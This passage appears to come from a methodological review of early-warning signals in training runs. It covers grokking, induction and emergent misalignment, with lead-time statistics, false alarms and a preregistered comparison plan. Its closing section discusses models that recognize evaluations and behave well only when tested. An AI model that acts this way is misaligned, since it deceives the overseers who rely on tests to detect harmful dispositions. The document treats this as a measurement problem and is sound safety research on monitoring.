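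Lin and Wang present the method as a probe of training dynamics, not as an alarm, and these objections matter less for that purpose. The ordered responses suggest that something about the network's state changes well before its test performance does. The order could also arise because a late change in weight decay leaves less time for small random differences to grow and disrupt it. Lin and Wang address a related worry by comparing changes that began only 500 epochs apart in three runs. The earlier changes pushed the copies onto clearly different paths and the later ones didn't, even though Lin and Wang followed both groups for several thousand epochs. That makes the alternative explanation less likely, at least in those three runs.

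### Freezing a measure and testing it on new runs

Researchers discover most predictors by looking back at finished runs, which is fine if they then freeze the measure and test it on new runs. The measure is available from the first step of a new run, so the whole lead time is usable.

Restricted loss is hard to freeze because the key frequencies change from run to run. Nanda and colleagues list them for five runs that differ only in their seeds:

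| Run | Key frequencies | Shared with the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | – |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | None |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | None |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 42 |

There are two matches, and random choice would produce 1.3 on average. Computing restricted loss on the new runs with the main run's list would delete the entire mechanism in two of them and three of its four frequencies in the other two.

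Nothing in the task favors one frequency over another. If we multiply every number by 3, modulo 113, all the sums stay correct, but a wave of frequency 14 becomes a wave of frequency 42. The frequencies the trained model uses must therefore depend on the random starting weights and on which pairs are in the training set. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so a random guess would almost certainly be wrong.

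Chughtai and colleagues found similar variation on permutations, where the counterparts of frequencies are mathematical objects called representations. Across 50 seeds, networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. In the main run, the network learned one representation at about epoch 250 and another at about epoch 50,000. Removing the first from the finished network raised the loss only to 0.0006, while removing the second raised it to 7.23. An alarm that fired at the first sign of either would have gone off almost 50,000 epochs before the network learned the representation it mainly relies on.

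A better option is to fix the search procedure in advance instead of the list. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the highest, and they report that the curves look broadly similar. This requires knowing that the network will use waves, but not which ones. It can also be computed in control runs, which have no finished mechanism to supply key frequencies, and a false-alarm rate can't be measured without a measure that works there. As with any search over many candidates, the threshold has to come from the highest readings in control runs.

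It may also be possible to predict the frequencies before training starts. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the initial weights might reveal which features a network will learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports this with an example in which the winning frequency already had a large magnitude and good alignment at the start. But the paper checks these starting values only after identifying the winner. A proper test would record the predicted frequencies at step 0 and compare them with the learned ones at the end of training.

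Howe's forecasts of induction show that this approach can work. Earlier research had identified the internal signal, attention to the previous token. Howe's rule uses whichever first-layer attention head has the strongest signal, so it means the same thing in every run. Howe calibrated the rule on one group of runs and then froze it. When the score reaches 0.10, the forecast is that induction will appear 825 to 1,125 steps later. This was right in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

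Testing the frozen rule also showed where it failed. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between signal and ability grew by a factor of 2.27, to roughly 2,200 steps, far outside the forecast window. Across 80 earlier runs, Howe found that the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability, regardless of training speed. Because this pattern was also found in hindsight, Howe froze a new rule, a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and tested it at a learning rate not used before. It was right in 5 out of 5 runs, but five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The new window is also much wider, covering 1,375 steps for an alarm at step 5,500, compared with 300 under the old rule.

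This kind of success depends on having seen the capability form before. Howe points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. If a capability has never appeared in any model, developers have no finished mechanism to study. They would have to find the precursor in a smaller model and hope that the capability forms the same way in the larger one.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues judge nearly all the evidence for internal early warning to be retrospective, and they say such signals need prospective tests before they can be considered reliable. The prospective work they cite is mainly about forecasting which texts a model will memorize from what smaller or partly trained models have memorized, rather than from their internals. Howe's tests of internal signals are prospective, but they cover only one ability in small transformers.

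Some signals from larger models would be fairly easy to test this way. Wang and colleagues chose their toxic-persona latent by comparing models that were already misaligned, so they relied on the same kind of hindsight. But unlike a set of key frequencies, the latent is a fixed direction in GPT-4o's activations, so anyone with access to the model could track it from the first step of a new fine-tuning run.

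## Which training runs are counted

A run has a lead time only if its behavior changed and the internal signal fired. Lead times therefore describe only one of four possible outcomes:

| | Transition | No transition |
|---|---|---|
| Signal fires | Lead time | False alarm |
| Signal doesn't fire | Missed transition | Correct silence |

A developer who gets an alarm during training doesn't yet know which column the run belongs in. The chance that a transition will follow is

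chance of a transition after an alarm = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of runs that undergo the transition, s is the share of those runs in which the signal fires first, and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose 20% of runs undergo the transition and the signal fires before every one. If it also fires in 5% of the other runs, a transition follows 83% of alarms. If it fires in half of the other runs, the figure is 33%. If it fires in all of them, the figure is 20%, which the developer knew before the alarm. The lead times are identical in all three cases, so a study of runs that underwent the transition can't tell them apart, however many it includes.

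### Collapses selected after the fact

Ecologists who study the collapse of lakes, reefs and populations often have only historical cases, which they choose because a collapse occurred. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to the mistake of a prosecutor who shows that an innocent person would rarely match the evidence and concludes that a person who matches is rarely innocent. Similarly, finding warning signs before most collapses does not show that most warning signs lead to a collapse.

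In the paper's simulations, populations lived under constant conditions with no tipping point approaching, and 266 of them collapsed by chance. (The paper gives the number of simulations as both 20,000 and 1,000, so the collapse rate was either 1.3% or 27%.) In the runs selected because they collapsed, variance tended to rise beforehand, as did autocorrelation (the similarity between successive readings). Ecologists usually read these trends as signs of an approaching tipping point. Here they probably appeared because the forces that restore a population weaken as it drifts toward the threshold, which makes its fluctuations larger and slower just before a chance collapse.

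Selection doesn't always have this effect. In a trial described in Boettiger's notebook entry *prosecutor's fallacy initial look* (2012), 129 of 1,000 populations collapsed, and trends in variance looked much the same in those that collapsed and those that survived. Showing this required data from the survivors. A follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that chance transitions happen fast, so any warning before them must also be short.

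Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid the problem. Unlike the history of a lake, the training of a small model is easy to repeat with a new seed. The experimenter just has to also report the runs in which nothing happened.

### A ratio that crosses in every run

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, reports a very long lead in grokking. The signal comes from a small clustering model that reads the network's activations without influencing its training. The clustering model learns a precision β, which is higher for tighter clusters. If all the cluster centers start at the same point, they stay together until β passes a critical value:

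βc = 1 / (variance of the activations along their most variable direction)

The centers can separate when β is above βc, so Yang treats the step at which β/βc passes 1 as the point when the network's activations first support distinct clusters.

Yang trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, with three seeds per setup. In the main setup, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the networks generalized at about step 8,900. According to Yang, the ratio at step 100 shows that the network is "eligible to grok", about 8,400 steps before there is any sign of it in test accuracy.

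| Setup | Ratio passes 1 (mean step) | Generalization (mean step) | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main: modulus 97, weight decay 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 | 3 of 3 |
| Modulus 113 | 39 | 6,633 | 3 of 3 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 | 3 of 3 |
| Half of the pairs for training, not 30% | 54 | 1,250 | 3 of 3 |
| No weight decay | 36 | not within 50,000 | 0 of 3 |

The ratio also passed 1 in all three control runs, which had no weight decay and did not generalize, and it ended higher in them than in any run that generalized. As an alarm for grokking, it therefore gave a false alarm in every control run, and its lead of more than 8,000 steps doesn't separate runs that generalize from runs that don't. Jäger and Füllsack identified systems that similarly always show warning signs. The timing of the crossing doesn't help either, since the ratio passed 1 latest in the setup that generalized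 first.

Yang interprets the crossing as making generalization possible, with weight decay determining how long it then takes. The data are compatible with this, but also with the crossing being unrelated to grokking. Distinguishing these explanations would require runs in which the ratio stays below 1, and there are none. Yang also writes that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and roughly when a network will generalize, because the time needed is proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23. But the crossing comes at step 36 or 37 regardless of weight decay, so the forecast depends entirely on the weight decay, which the developer chose before training began.

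The paper also reports two leads for DINO, a method of training image networks without labels. When Yang removed one of DINO's safeguards against collapse, the ratio diverged from a normal run's at epoch 2, while clustering accuracy didn't diverge until epoch 10. When Yang removed a different component partway through training, the ratio jumped within a single batch. Yang cautions that both leads rest on thresholds chosen after the fact and on one seed per condition, and that detection times need an analysis of false positives over several seeds. With only one normal run, we don't know how much normal runs differ from each other. Using smaller batches also moved the ratio by epoch 2, so an alarm for any departure from normal would have flagged that run too, even though it ended with better clustering than the normal one (70% against 55%).

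### Unfinished runs and unsuitable controls

Yang stopped the runs without weight decay at step 50,000. Networks with weight decay of 0.2 and 0.1 took about 88,000 and 147,000 steps on average to generalize, so they would also have looked like failures if stopped at step 50,000. In Xu, one of 12 modular-arithmetic control runs without weight decay generalized late, at step 41,700. If training had stopped at step 40,000, an alarm in that run would have counted as false.

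Stopping early can also shorten the average lead, because it removes the slow runs. Across Yang's six nonzero levels of weight decay, the mean lead is about 53,500 steps. Without the two slowest levels, it is about 21,500.

An experimenter can deal with the first problem by stating a horizon. For example, an alarm might count as correct if the transition follows within 50,000 steps, and every control run then has to continue for at least that long after its alarm. A run that ends without a transition can still help estimate the average lead, because if the transition does come later, the lead is at least the number of steps trained since the alarm. Turnbull's estimator for interval-censored data can use this lower bound.

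A control run should also fail for a reason that could arise where the alarm will be used. Besides the commutator defect, Xu measured the gap between two eigenvalues of a matrix built from recent weight updates. The gap shrank before generalization in all 12 runs with weight decay and in only one of the 12 controls, which generalized late. That is a far better record than the defect's, but all 12 controls lacked weight decay, so the shrinkage may reflect weight decay rather than the coming generalization. The two operations that never generalized even with weight decay would be a harder test. Xu also calculates the shrinkage up to the step at which a run generalizes, which most control runs never reach.

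### Missing onsets in Xu's data

Xu trained 13 runs on SCAN, a command-translation task. Twelve generalized, and 11 of those had an internal onset. Xu's introduction reports a positive lead in "11 of 11" runs, which correctly describes the order of internal onset and generalization in the runs that had both. The detection rate is 11 of 12 (95% interval 62% to 99.8%), because one run generalized at step 2,500 without an alarm.

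For Dyck, the parentheses task, the paper reports 14 runs with a positive lead in its summary and results text but 15 in its introduction. Its table lists 15 leads from 16 runs. Recalculating Xu's fit of lead against grokking time from all 15 rows reproduces the published exponent and R², so 14 is probably a mistake.

In each of the two tasks, one run didn't generalize, and the tables leave it out. These two runs had the same weight decay as the rest, so they would be better controls than runs without weight decay. It would be useful to know whether the defect passed its threshold in them.

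Many more onsets are missing from the modular-arithmetic study. Xu trained 108 runs, covering six operations, six learning rates and three seeds. The networks generalized at every learning rate on four of the operations, but only 43 of these 72 runs had a detectable onset and were included in the fit of lead against grokking time. The other 29 were probably mostly fast runs, since Xu gives no mean lead for the fastest learning rate, at which the networks generalized after about 200 steps.

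Leaving these runs out makes the signal look more dependable than it was. Giving each a lead of zero would be arbitrary, because a missed transition isn't the same as a simultaneous alarm. If fewer than half of the onsets are missing, the median can be found without assigning the missed transitions a value, by ranking them below every measured lead. For the 43 measured runs, the median is the 22nd-shortest lead. For all 72, it falls between the seventh- and eighth-shortest measured leads. On SCAN, where only one onset is missing, including that run lowers the median only slightly, from 6,200 steps to 6,000.

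### Screening for clear transitions

Some studies choose their runs before taking any measurements. For their parity task, Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their seeds. By the end of training, 177 had a test accuracy of at least 95%. Lin and Wang also required at least 5,000 epochs between 99% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, and fewer than 1,000 epochs for test accuracy to climb from 55% to 75%. That left 105 runs, of which they analyzed the first 30.

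This screening suited their weight-decay experiments, which needed a long plateau and a clear date of generalization. An average lead time from the same runs would be badly biased. Suppose a signal always fires at the start of the plateau, and plateau lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3,000 epochs. The mean lead over all runs is 3,000 epochs. Only 19% of the runs have plateaus of at least 5,000 epochs, and their mean lead is 8,000 epochs.

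Requiring a sharp transition adds to the bias because it excludes runs in which test accuracy climbs slowly, which is itself a warning. But screening can't explain the short lead of restricted loss in this task, since a long plateau leaves more room for a lead.

The 823 networks that didn't reach 95% would make unusually good controls because they had the same task, data and weight decay as the successful ones. Some might have generalized after the 10,000-epoch limit, though. Lin and Wang used the first 16 seeds for modular addition without screening them, so an average lead from those runs wouldn't have the bias from screening.

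### Why lead appears to grow faster than training time

Xu fits the lead to a power of the grokking time, the step at which the network generalizes. The exponents are 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Xu concludes that the lead grows more than proportionally with grokking time, which would make the defect most useful where training takes longest.

But an exponent above one doesn't require any connection between the signal and generalization. Let T be the grokking time and O the internal onset, so that the lead is T − O. Suppose that O grows in proportion to T^b, and let r be the ratio O/T. The exponent that a power-law fit would find near a given T is the slope of ln(T − O) against ln T:

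local exponent = (1 − b·r) / (1 − r) = 1 + r·(1 − b) / (1 − r)

When b is less than 1, the second term is positive and the exponent is above 1. If the signal always fires at the same step, b is 0 and the exponent is 1/(1 − r). If that step is 20% of the way to generalization, the local exponent is 1.25.

Xu's SCAN runs are close to this case. Their grokking times vary 68-fold, from 1,700 to 115,000 steps, but their onsets range only from 700 to 3,000, and b is about 0.28. Replacing every onset with step 1,000, as if the alarm measured nothing, gives almost the same scaling law. The exponent is 1.21 and the R² is 0.985, compared with 1.18 and 0.990 for Xu's measured onsets. The R² is high in both cases because T is on both axes, and the lead is nearly equal to T when the onset comes early.

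The law also can't hold for long training runs, because a lead can't be longer than the time to generalization. The slowest SCAN run generalized at step 115,000, but the fitted curve gives it a lead of about 139,000 steps.

On Dyck, the evidence for an exponent above one is weak. The estimate is 1.13 with a standard error of 0.10, so it is only 1.3 standard errors above one. The result also depends on a single run, which generalized at step 1,200 with a lead of 200. Without that run, the exponent is 0.97.

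Sign tests have the same weakness as the power-law fit. The defect rose before generalization in all 12 modular-arithmetic runs, and Xu reports a p-value of 0.0002 for this result. A signal that fired at step 100 of every run would get the same p-value.

Plotting the onset itself against the grokking time is more informative. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the defect had its onset at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In the three Dyck runs with learning rate 0.0001, the order is reversed:

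| Seed | Internal onset | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 2024 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 42 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

The run with the earliest alarm generalized last. Three runs are too few to show that early alarms predict late generalization, but they don't support using an alarm to date the transition. For a signal like Howe's, which came about 84% of the way to induction regardless of training speed, b and the exponent are both close to 1. An exponent well above 1 is therefore a reason to suspect that the signal depends more on the start of training than on the transition.

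### How many runs a lead time needs

The number of runs needed depends on how much the lead varies between them. If σ is the standard deviation of the lead across runs and δ is the mean lead to be detected, then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)² = 7.84 · (σ/δ)²

gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. If leads vary by 100 steps between runs, detecting a mean lead of 50 steps takes about 32 runs, and detecting 25 steps takes about 126. With only three runs, the 95% interval around the mean would be 248 steps wide on each side.

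Three runs can be enough when the lead is long and consistent. Xu's SCAN runs at learning rate 0.0001 had leads of 5,800, 5,300 and 6,200 steps. Their mean is 5,767, with a 95% interval from about 4,600 to 6,900. At learning rate 0.0005, the mean is almost the same, 5,933 steps, but the leads were 800, 14,500 and 2,500, and the interval runs from about −12,600 to +24,500. (That interval is crude, since it assumes a normal distribution and these three leads are very uneven.)

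Pooling runs with different learning rates gives a larger sample but makes the average less meaningful. The mean of all 11 SCAN leads is about 18,000 steps, but it drops to 8,650 without the slowest run.

The formula includes only runs in which the transition occurs and the signal fires. In Lin and Wang's parity task, 17.7% of the runs reached 95% accuracy, so an experimenter would have to train about 180 networks to get 32 that did, and more if the signal failed to fire in some of them. The other 150 or so could serve as controls, well over the 59 needed to show that the false-alarm rate is below 5% when the signal fires in none of them.

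## A comparison plan fixed before the training runs

A lead time is more convincing if the experimenter makes every choice that could affect it before training the runs used to measure it. The plan below does this for a hypothetical study of emergent misalignment. The experimenter fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model 40 times on bad medical advice and 40 times on the same questions with sound answers. The experimenter uses eight runs of each kind to choose probes, questions and thresholds, and does not use the other 32 of each kind until the test.

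The main claim is that the best of 20 internal scores reaches its alarm threshold before the best of 20 behavioral metrics does, given the same budget and false-alarm rate. If that holds, the experimenter tests a second claim, that the activations themselves change before the answers do. This second test needs a larger behavioral sample.

### Every number in the plan

| Decision | Setting |
|---|---|
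| Runs | 40 harmful and 40 benign, in pairs with the same seed; seeds 1–8 for development, 9–40 for the test |
| Schedule | 120 steps; both measurements every 5 steps (24 checkpoints); adapter saved at every step |
| Transition | At least 10% of 1,000 answers judged harmful at step 120 |
| Candidates | 20 internal scores, 20 behavioral metrics |
| Budget per checkpoint | 100 judged answers, or activations on 2,000 prompts |
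| Budget for building candidates | The equivalent of 8,000 judged answers per side |
| Onset, both sides | First checkpoint above a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of benign runs |
| Tie | Lead of zero |
| Missing onset | Counts as step 125 |
| Main result | Mean lead over the harmful test runs with a transition, with a 95% interval |

The budget is again based on the assumption that one judged answer takes the same resources as reading the activations on 20 prompts. The experimenter should measure the real ratio before starting. Over 80 runs, each side can use the equivalent of 192,000 judged answers for readings and 8,000 for building its candidates. The final test of 1,000 answers per run doesn't count toward either side's budget.

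The experimenter sets thresholds the same way for internal and behavioral signals. For each candidate, the experimenter compares each of the eight benign development runs with the average of the other seven at the same step, and records the run's largest excess at any checkpoint. The threshold is the mean of these eight maxima plus 2.01 times their standard deviation. A new benign run will exceed it 5% of the time if the maxima are roughly normally distributed. Using the highest of the eight as the threshold would raise that to 11%. For a metric that counts flagged answers, the threshold is at least three flags, in case all eight maxima are zero. For each type of signal, the experimenter then selects the candidate with the earliest average onset in the eight harmful development runs.

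In the test, every run with a transition contributes one lead time, however many checkpoints it has. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a set of preregistered experiments on learned representations, likewise bases its decisions on separate pairs of training runs. The missing-onset rule keeps a run in the average when one signal never fires. It applies equally to both signals and usually understates the gap, because the real onset, if there is one, comes after step 120. The experimenter also reports the number of runs in which the internal signal came first, tied or came last.

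If the 95% interval for the mean lead lies above zero, the experimenter repeats the behavioral measurements with 500 answers per checkpoint and resets the threshold on the same eight benign runs. This takes 768,000 more answers, almost four times the number originally allotted to the behavioral measurements, so it makes little sense unless there is a lead to explain.

### The order of the decisions

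1. Before any training, write down everything in the table, including the full list of 40 candidates.
2. Train the 16 development runs, set the thresholds and choose a winner on each side.
3. Freeze the winners, thresholds and analysis code in a document with a public timestamp.
4. Train the 64 test runs and run the frozen code on them once.
5. Carry out the second pass, and examine tied runs at the steps between checkpoints.

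The definition of the transition has to come first because it determines which runs have a lead time. An experimenter who picked the 10% figure after seeing the curves could move runs into or out of the average. The experimenter must list the candidate signals before the development runs, or nobody can count how many were considered. Thresholds depend on the noise in benign runs, so the experimenter has to set them after the development runs. They must be fixed before the test runs, because a small adjustment afterward could turn ties into leads.

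Fixing the seeds in advance also protects an honest experimenter from appearing to cherry-pick. *Two Routes to the Middle* (2026), a study of image models, chose its seeds by number before the runs. In one experiment, the first three seeds had a mean accuracy of 69.60%, the same as the three best of 16, while all 16 averaged 68.88%.

Software can enforce the fourth step. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that predict fluid flow, the code for the later experiments would not open a sealed test set unless the registered plan was present and unmodified. A frozen script opened each set once. The study amended its first plan seven minutes after registering it, following two short trial runs but before any evaluation. Such an amendment is harmless if it is dated and gives a reason.

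A third party should timestamp the plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) published a hash of its plan, a string that changes if anyone edits the file, but recorded the time of the freeze only in a private repository. A reader can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but not to confirm when the plan was written.

The experimenter will probably think of more analyses after seeing the results, and these are fine if they are labeled correctly. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each of its analyses as preregistered, exploratory, pilot, or post hoc with a rule written before the result was known.

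### What 32 runs of each kind can establish

A signal that fires in none of the 32 benign test runs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 9%, since a signal with that rate would produce no false alarms in 32 runs about 5% of the time (0.91^32 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, if 2% of a developer's fine-tuning runs turned harmful, fewer than one alarm in five would be real.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of activation monitors for AI agents, applies the same arithmetic when setting thresholds. One setting had only 23 negative cases, so even zero false alarms would have left a true rate of 12% possible, and the procedure set no threshold for a 5% or 10% budget. By that standard, eight benign runs are far too few to establish a 5% false-alarm rate, and the plan's 5% is only a target. Choosing the candidate that fires earliest also favors those whose thresholds came out low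 by luck. If either signal fires in five or more of the 32 benign test runs, the thresholds count as failed and the comparison supports no conclusion about the lead. A signal with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 2% chance of firing that often.

A larger calibration set isn't always enough. In another setting from the same study, a threshold set using 100 negative cases had an estimated upper limit of 8.9% on its false alarm rate, but the rate on test cases was 18.7%.

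The benign runs can't confirm that the two false-alarm rates are equal, either. Even if the rates were equal, three runs that each set off exactly one signal would all set off the same one a quarter of the time.

With 32 runs, there is an 80% chance of detecting a mean lead of about half the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 20 steps, the detectable mean lead is about 10 steps. Much smaller samples can be misleading. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* reports a fixed alarm rule that fired in none of the five grokking runs in one group of seeds. In the grokking runs where it did fire, the leads ranged from −226 to 2,426 steps.

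All 80 runs use one model and one subject, so the result may not hold for others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) instead fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. It found large differences in susceptibility between models, but couldn't measure how much results vary between seeds of the same combination. A lead-time study needs many seeds first, because without them, a real lead can't be distinguished from variation between runs.

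### How to read each result

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Internal lead with 100 answers, still there with 500 | Good evidence that the internal score changes first in this setup, unless behavior changed earlier at rates too low for 500 answers to detect |
| Internal lead with 100 answers, gone with 500 | A cost advantage, not precedence; the score may still be the better alarm |
| Only the chosen probe leads; the other 19 don't | A usable alarm for this model and data; weak evidence of a general internal change |
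| Most runs tie | The order within 5 steps is unknown; measure both signals at the saved steps in between |
| Behavior leads | The behavioral test is the better alarm at this budget; an internal change outside the 20 candidates may still have come first |
| Interval for the mean lead includes zero | No lead shown; if the upper end is below 10 steps, a lead long enough to be useful is unlikely |
| Fewer than 24 of the 32 harmful runs turn harmful | Premise not met; no conclusion about lead time |

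*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* also listed "premise not met" in advance as a possible result. Without such a rule, an experimenter whose runs mostly stay safe will be tempted to lower the threshold for harm until enough runs count as harmful.

A numerical example shows how the second result can arise. Suppose the harmful-answer rate follows the curve of the simulated run, sped up so that its midpoint is at step 60 and w is 6 steps, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The plan's rule will then typically require 6 flags out of 100 answers, or 13 out of 500. The expected number of flags reaches 6 out of 100 at about step 48 and 13 out of 500 at about step 41. An internal score with its onset at step 41 would lead by 7 steps in the first pass and have no lead in the second, even though the model is the same in both.

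The experimenter chose the probe in the third result using other runs, so the result isn't a product of the search. But if models change internally before they misbehave, related probes should usually show some of the lead too. When 19 out of 20 don't, the lead in the remaining probe may depend on a detail of this dataset, and the experimenter should repeat the test on another dataset before relying on it.

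### Preregistered and prospective tests so far

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how psychology and the social sciences responded to their replication crisis with reforms such as preregistration, larger samples and corrections for multiple comparisons. Preregistration has started to appear in interpretability too. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper on what goes wrong when models are merged, lists fourteen predictions fixed in advance, of which seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Retrospective reports of lead time rarely include such failures.

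The closest published match to the plan is Howe's work on induction, which used frozen rules, new seeds and control runs. Howe also published the plans in a dated public repository before the data existed, and lists every failed prediction. In one of those failures, Howe had registered rank correlation as the measure for comparing the internal signal with training loss, and the two tied on it even though the internal signal gave a much longer warning. Preregistration stops an experimenter from changing the measure afterwards, but the registered measure can still be a poor choice.

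Howe's comparison also differs from the plan in some ways. It doesn't give both sides equal budgets or equal search, though it does give the loss rule the best threshold in hindsight, which favors the behavioral signal. The repository is Howe's own, not a third party's.

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) also includes a preregistered prediction about timing. Li and Sreedhar trained small models that learn to follow a girl's name with "she" and later lose the rule. They predicted that the gap between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" would cross zero at about the time accuracy collapsed. In the two runs where the measure was valid, the gap crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. These times differ by at most one checkpoint, since checkpoints were 100 steps apart, and Li and Sreedhar describe the changes as simultaneous. Both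 measurements come from the model's outputs, so the experiment doesn't test whether an internal signal changes before behavior does.

The most important parts of the plan are fixing thresholds in advance and counting false alarms, and other studies do both. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) set alarm thresholds for image models on separate control runs, four per setup, and scored the alarms on 41 other runs, including some in which the model never got worse. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can warn that a model is about to fall into a repetition loop while writing an answer. They set every threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation answers raised an alarm, tuned six simple baselines by the same rule, and added random alarms for comparison. The probes' first alarm usually came before the loop in two of three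 models, but mostly after it in the third. None of the baselines gave early warning much more often than random alarms did. These warnings come within a single answer, not during training, but the procedure would be easy to apply to training runs.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have preregistered a lead-time comparison for emergent misalignment, or given the internal and behavioral signals equal budgets and equal searches. The closest misalignment study is by Nghiem and colleagues, who chose their threshold on calibration runs and tested it on held-out datasets.

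### Objections to equal budgets and equal searches

Equal budgets preserve the main advantage of internal readings, which is their low cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes outperformed language models at classifying text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Because the plan equalizes spending rather than sample sizes, the internal side gets 2,000 prompts for every 100 answers. The experimenter can also recompute the internal onsets from 100 of those prompts, which cost as much as five answers. If the internal signal still leads, the probe gives earlier warning at a twentieth of the cost of the behavioral test.

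A developer can also combine the two. The Gemini study reduced errors further by sending a language model the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, although the error bars were wide. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* similarly points out that an activation reading that takes little compute can be useful as a first filter even if it adds no predictive information. A study of lead time can't determine which combination a developer should use.

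A search over prompts could also bias the comparison the other way, toward behavioral signals, because with enough attempts someone can get a harmful answer out of almost any model. The plan limits this by allowing only 20 behavioral candidates, with a fixed budget for building them, and by giving the same prompts to the benign runs. If a question provokes harmful answers from a benign model, its threshold rises. A stricter plan could follow *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which has an AI agent search for unusual behavior in models and requires the agent to name the metric, the baseline rate and a single statistical test before writing any prompts.

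Strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide modest leads, but the plan needs few of them because it tests only one candidate per side. It also doesn't require the measured lead to reach 10 steps, because if the true lead were exactly 10, the measured mean would fall short half the time. *Two Routes to the Middle* warns that rules of this kind have at most 50% power. A modest lead is hard to detect mainly because the number of runs is small.

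The hardest objection to answer is that a model may recognize a test and behave well in it, and then no behavioral testing budget is large enough. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that recognizing the test could invalidate a measurement in either direction, because a model might also misbehave when it realizes its actions have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls the problem "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

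It is unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested matters in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested affected its safety-relevant behavior, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. But adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, so activations recorded on test prompts may also differ from those in normal use.

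The plan can reduce the problem by taking half of its questions from ordinary user conversations. It should also list separately any harmful run in which the internal signal fires but the answers stay harmless. Such a run has no lead time to measure, but calling its alarm false would assume that the model isn't hiding harmful behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues that suggests a more direct remedy. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An experimenter with access to the activations could make the same adjustment before sampling answers, and include the result among the 20 behavioral metrics.
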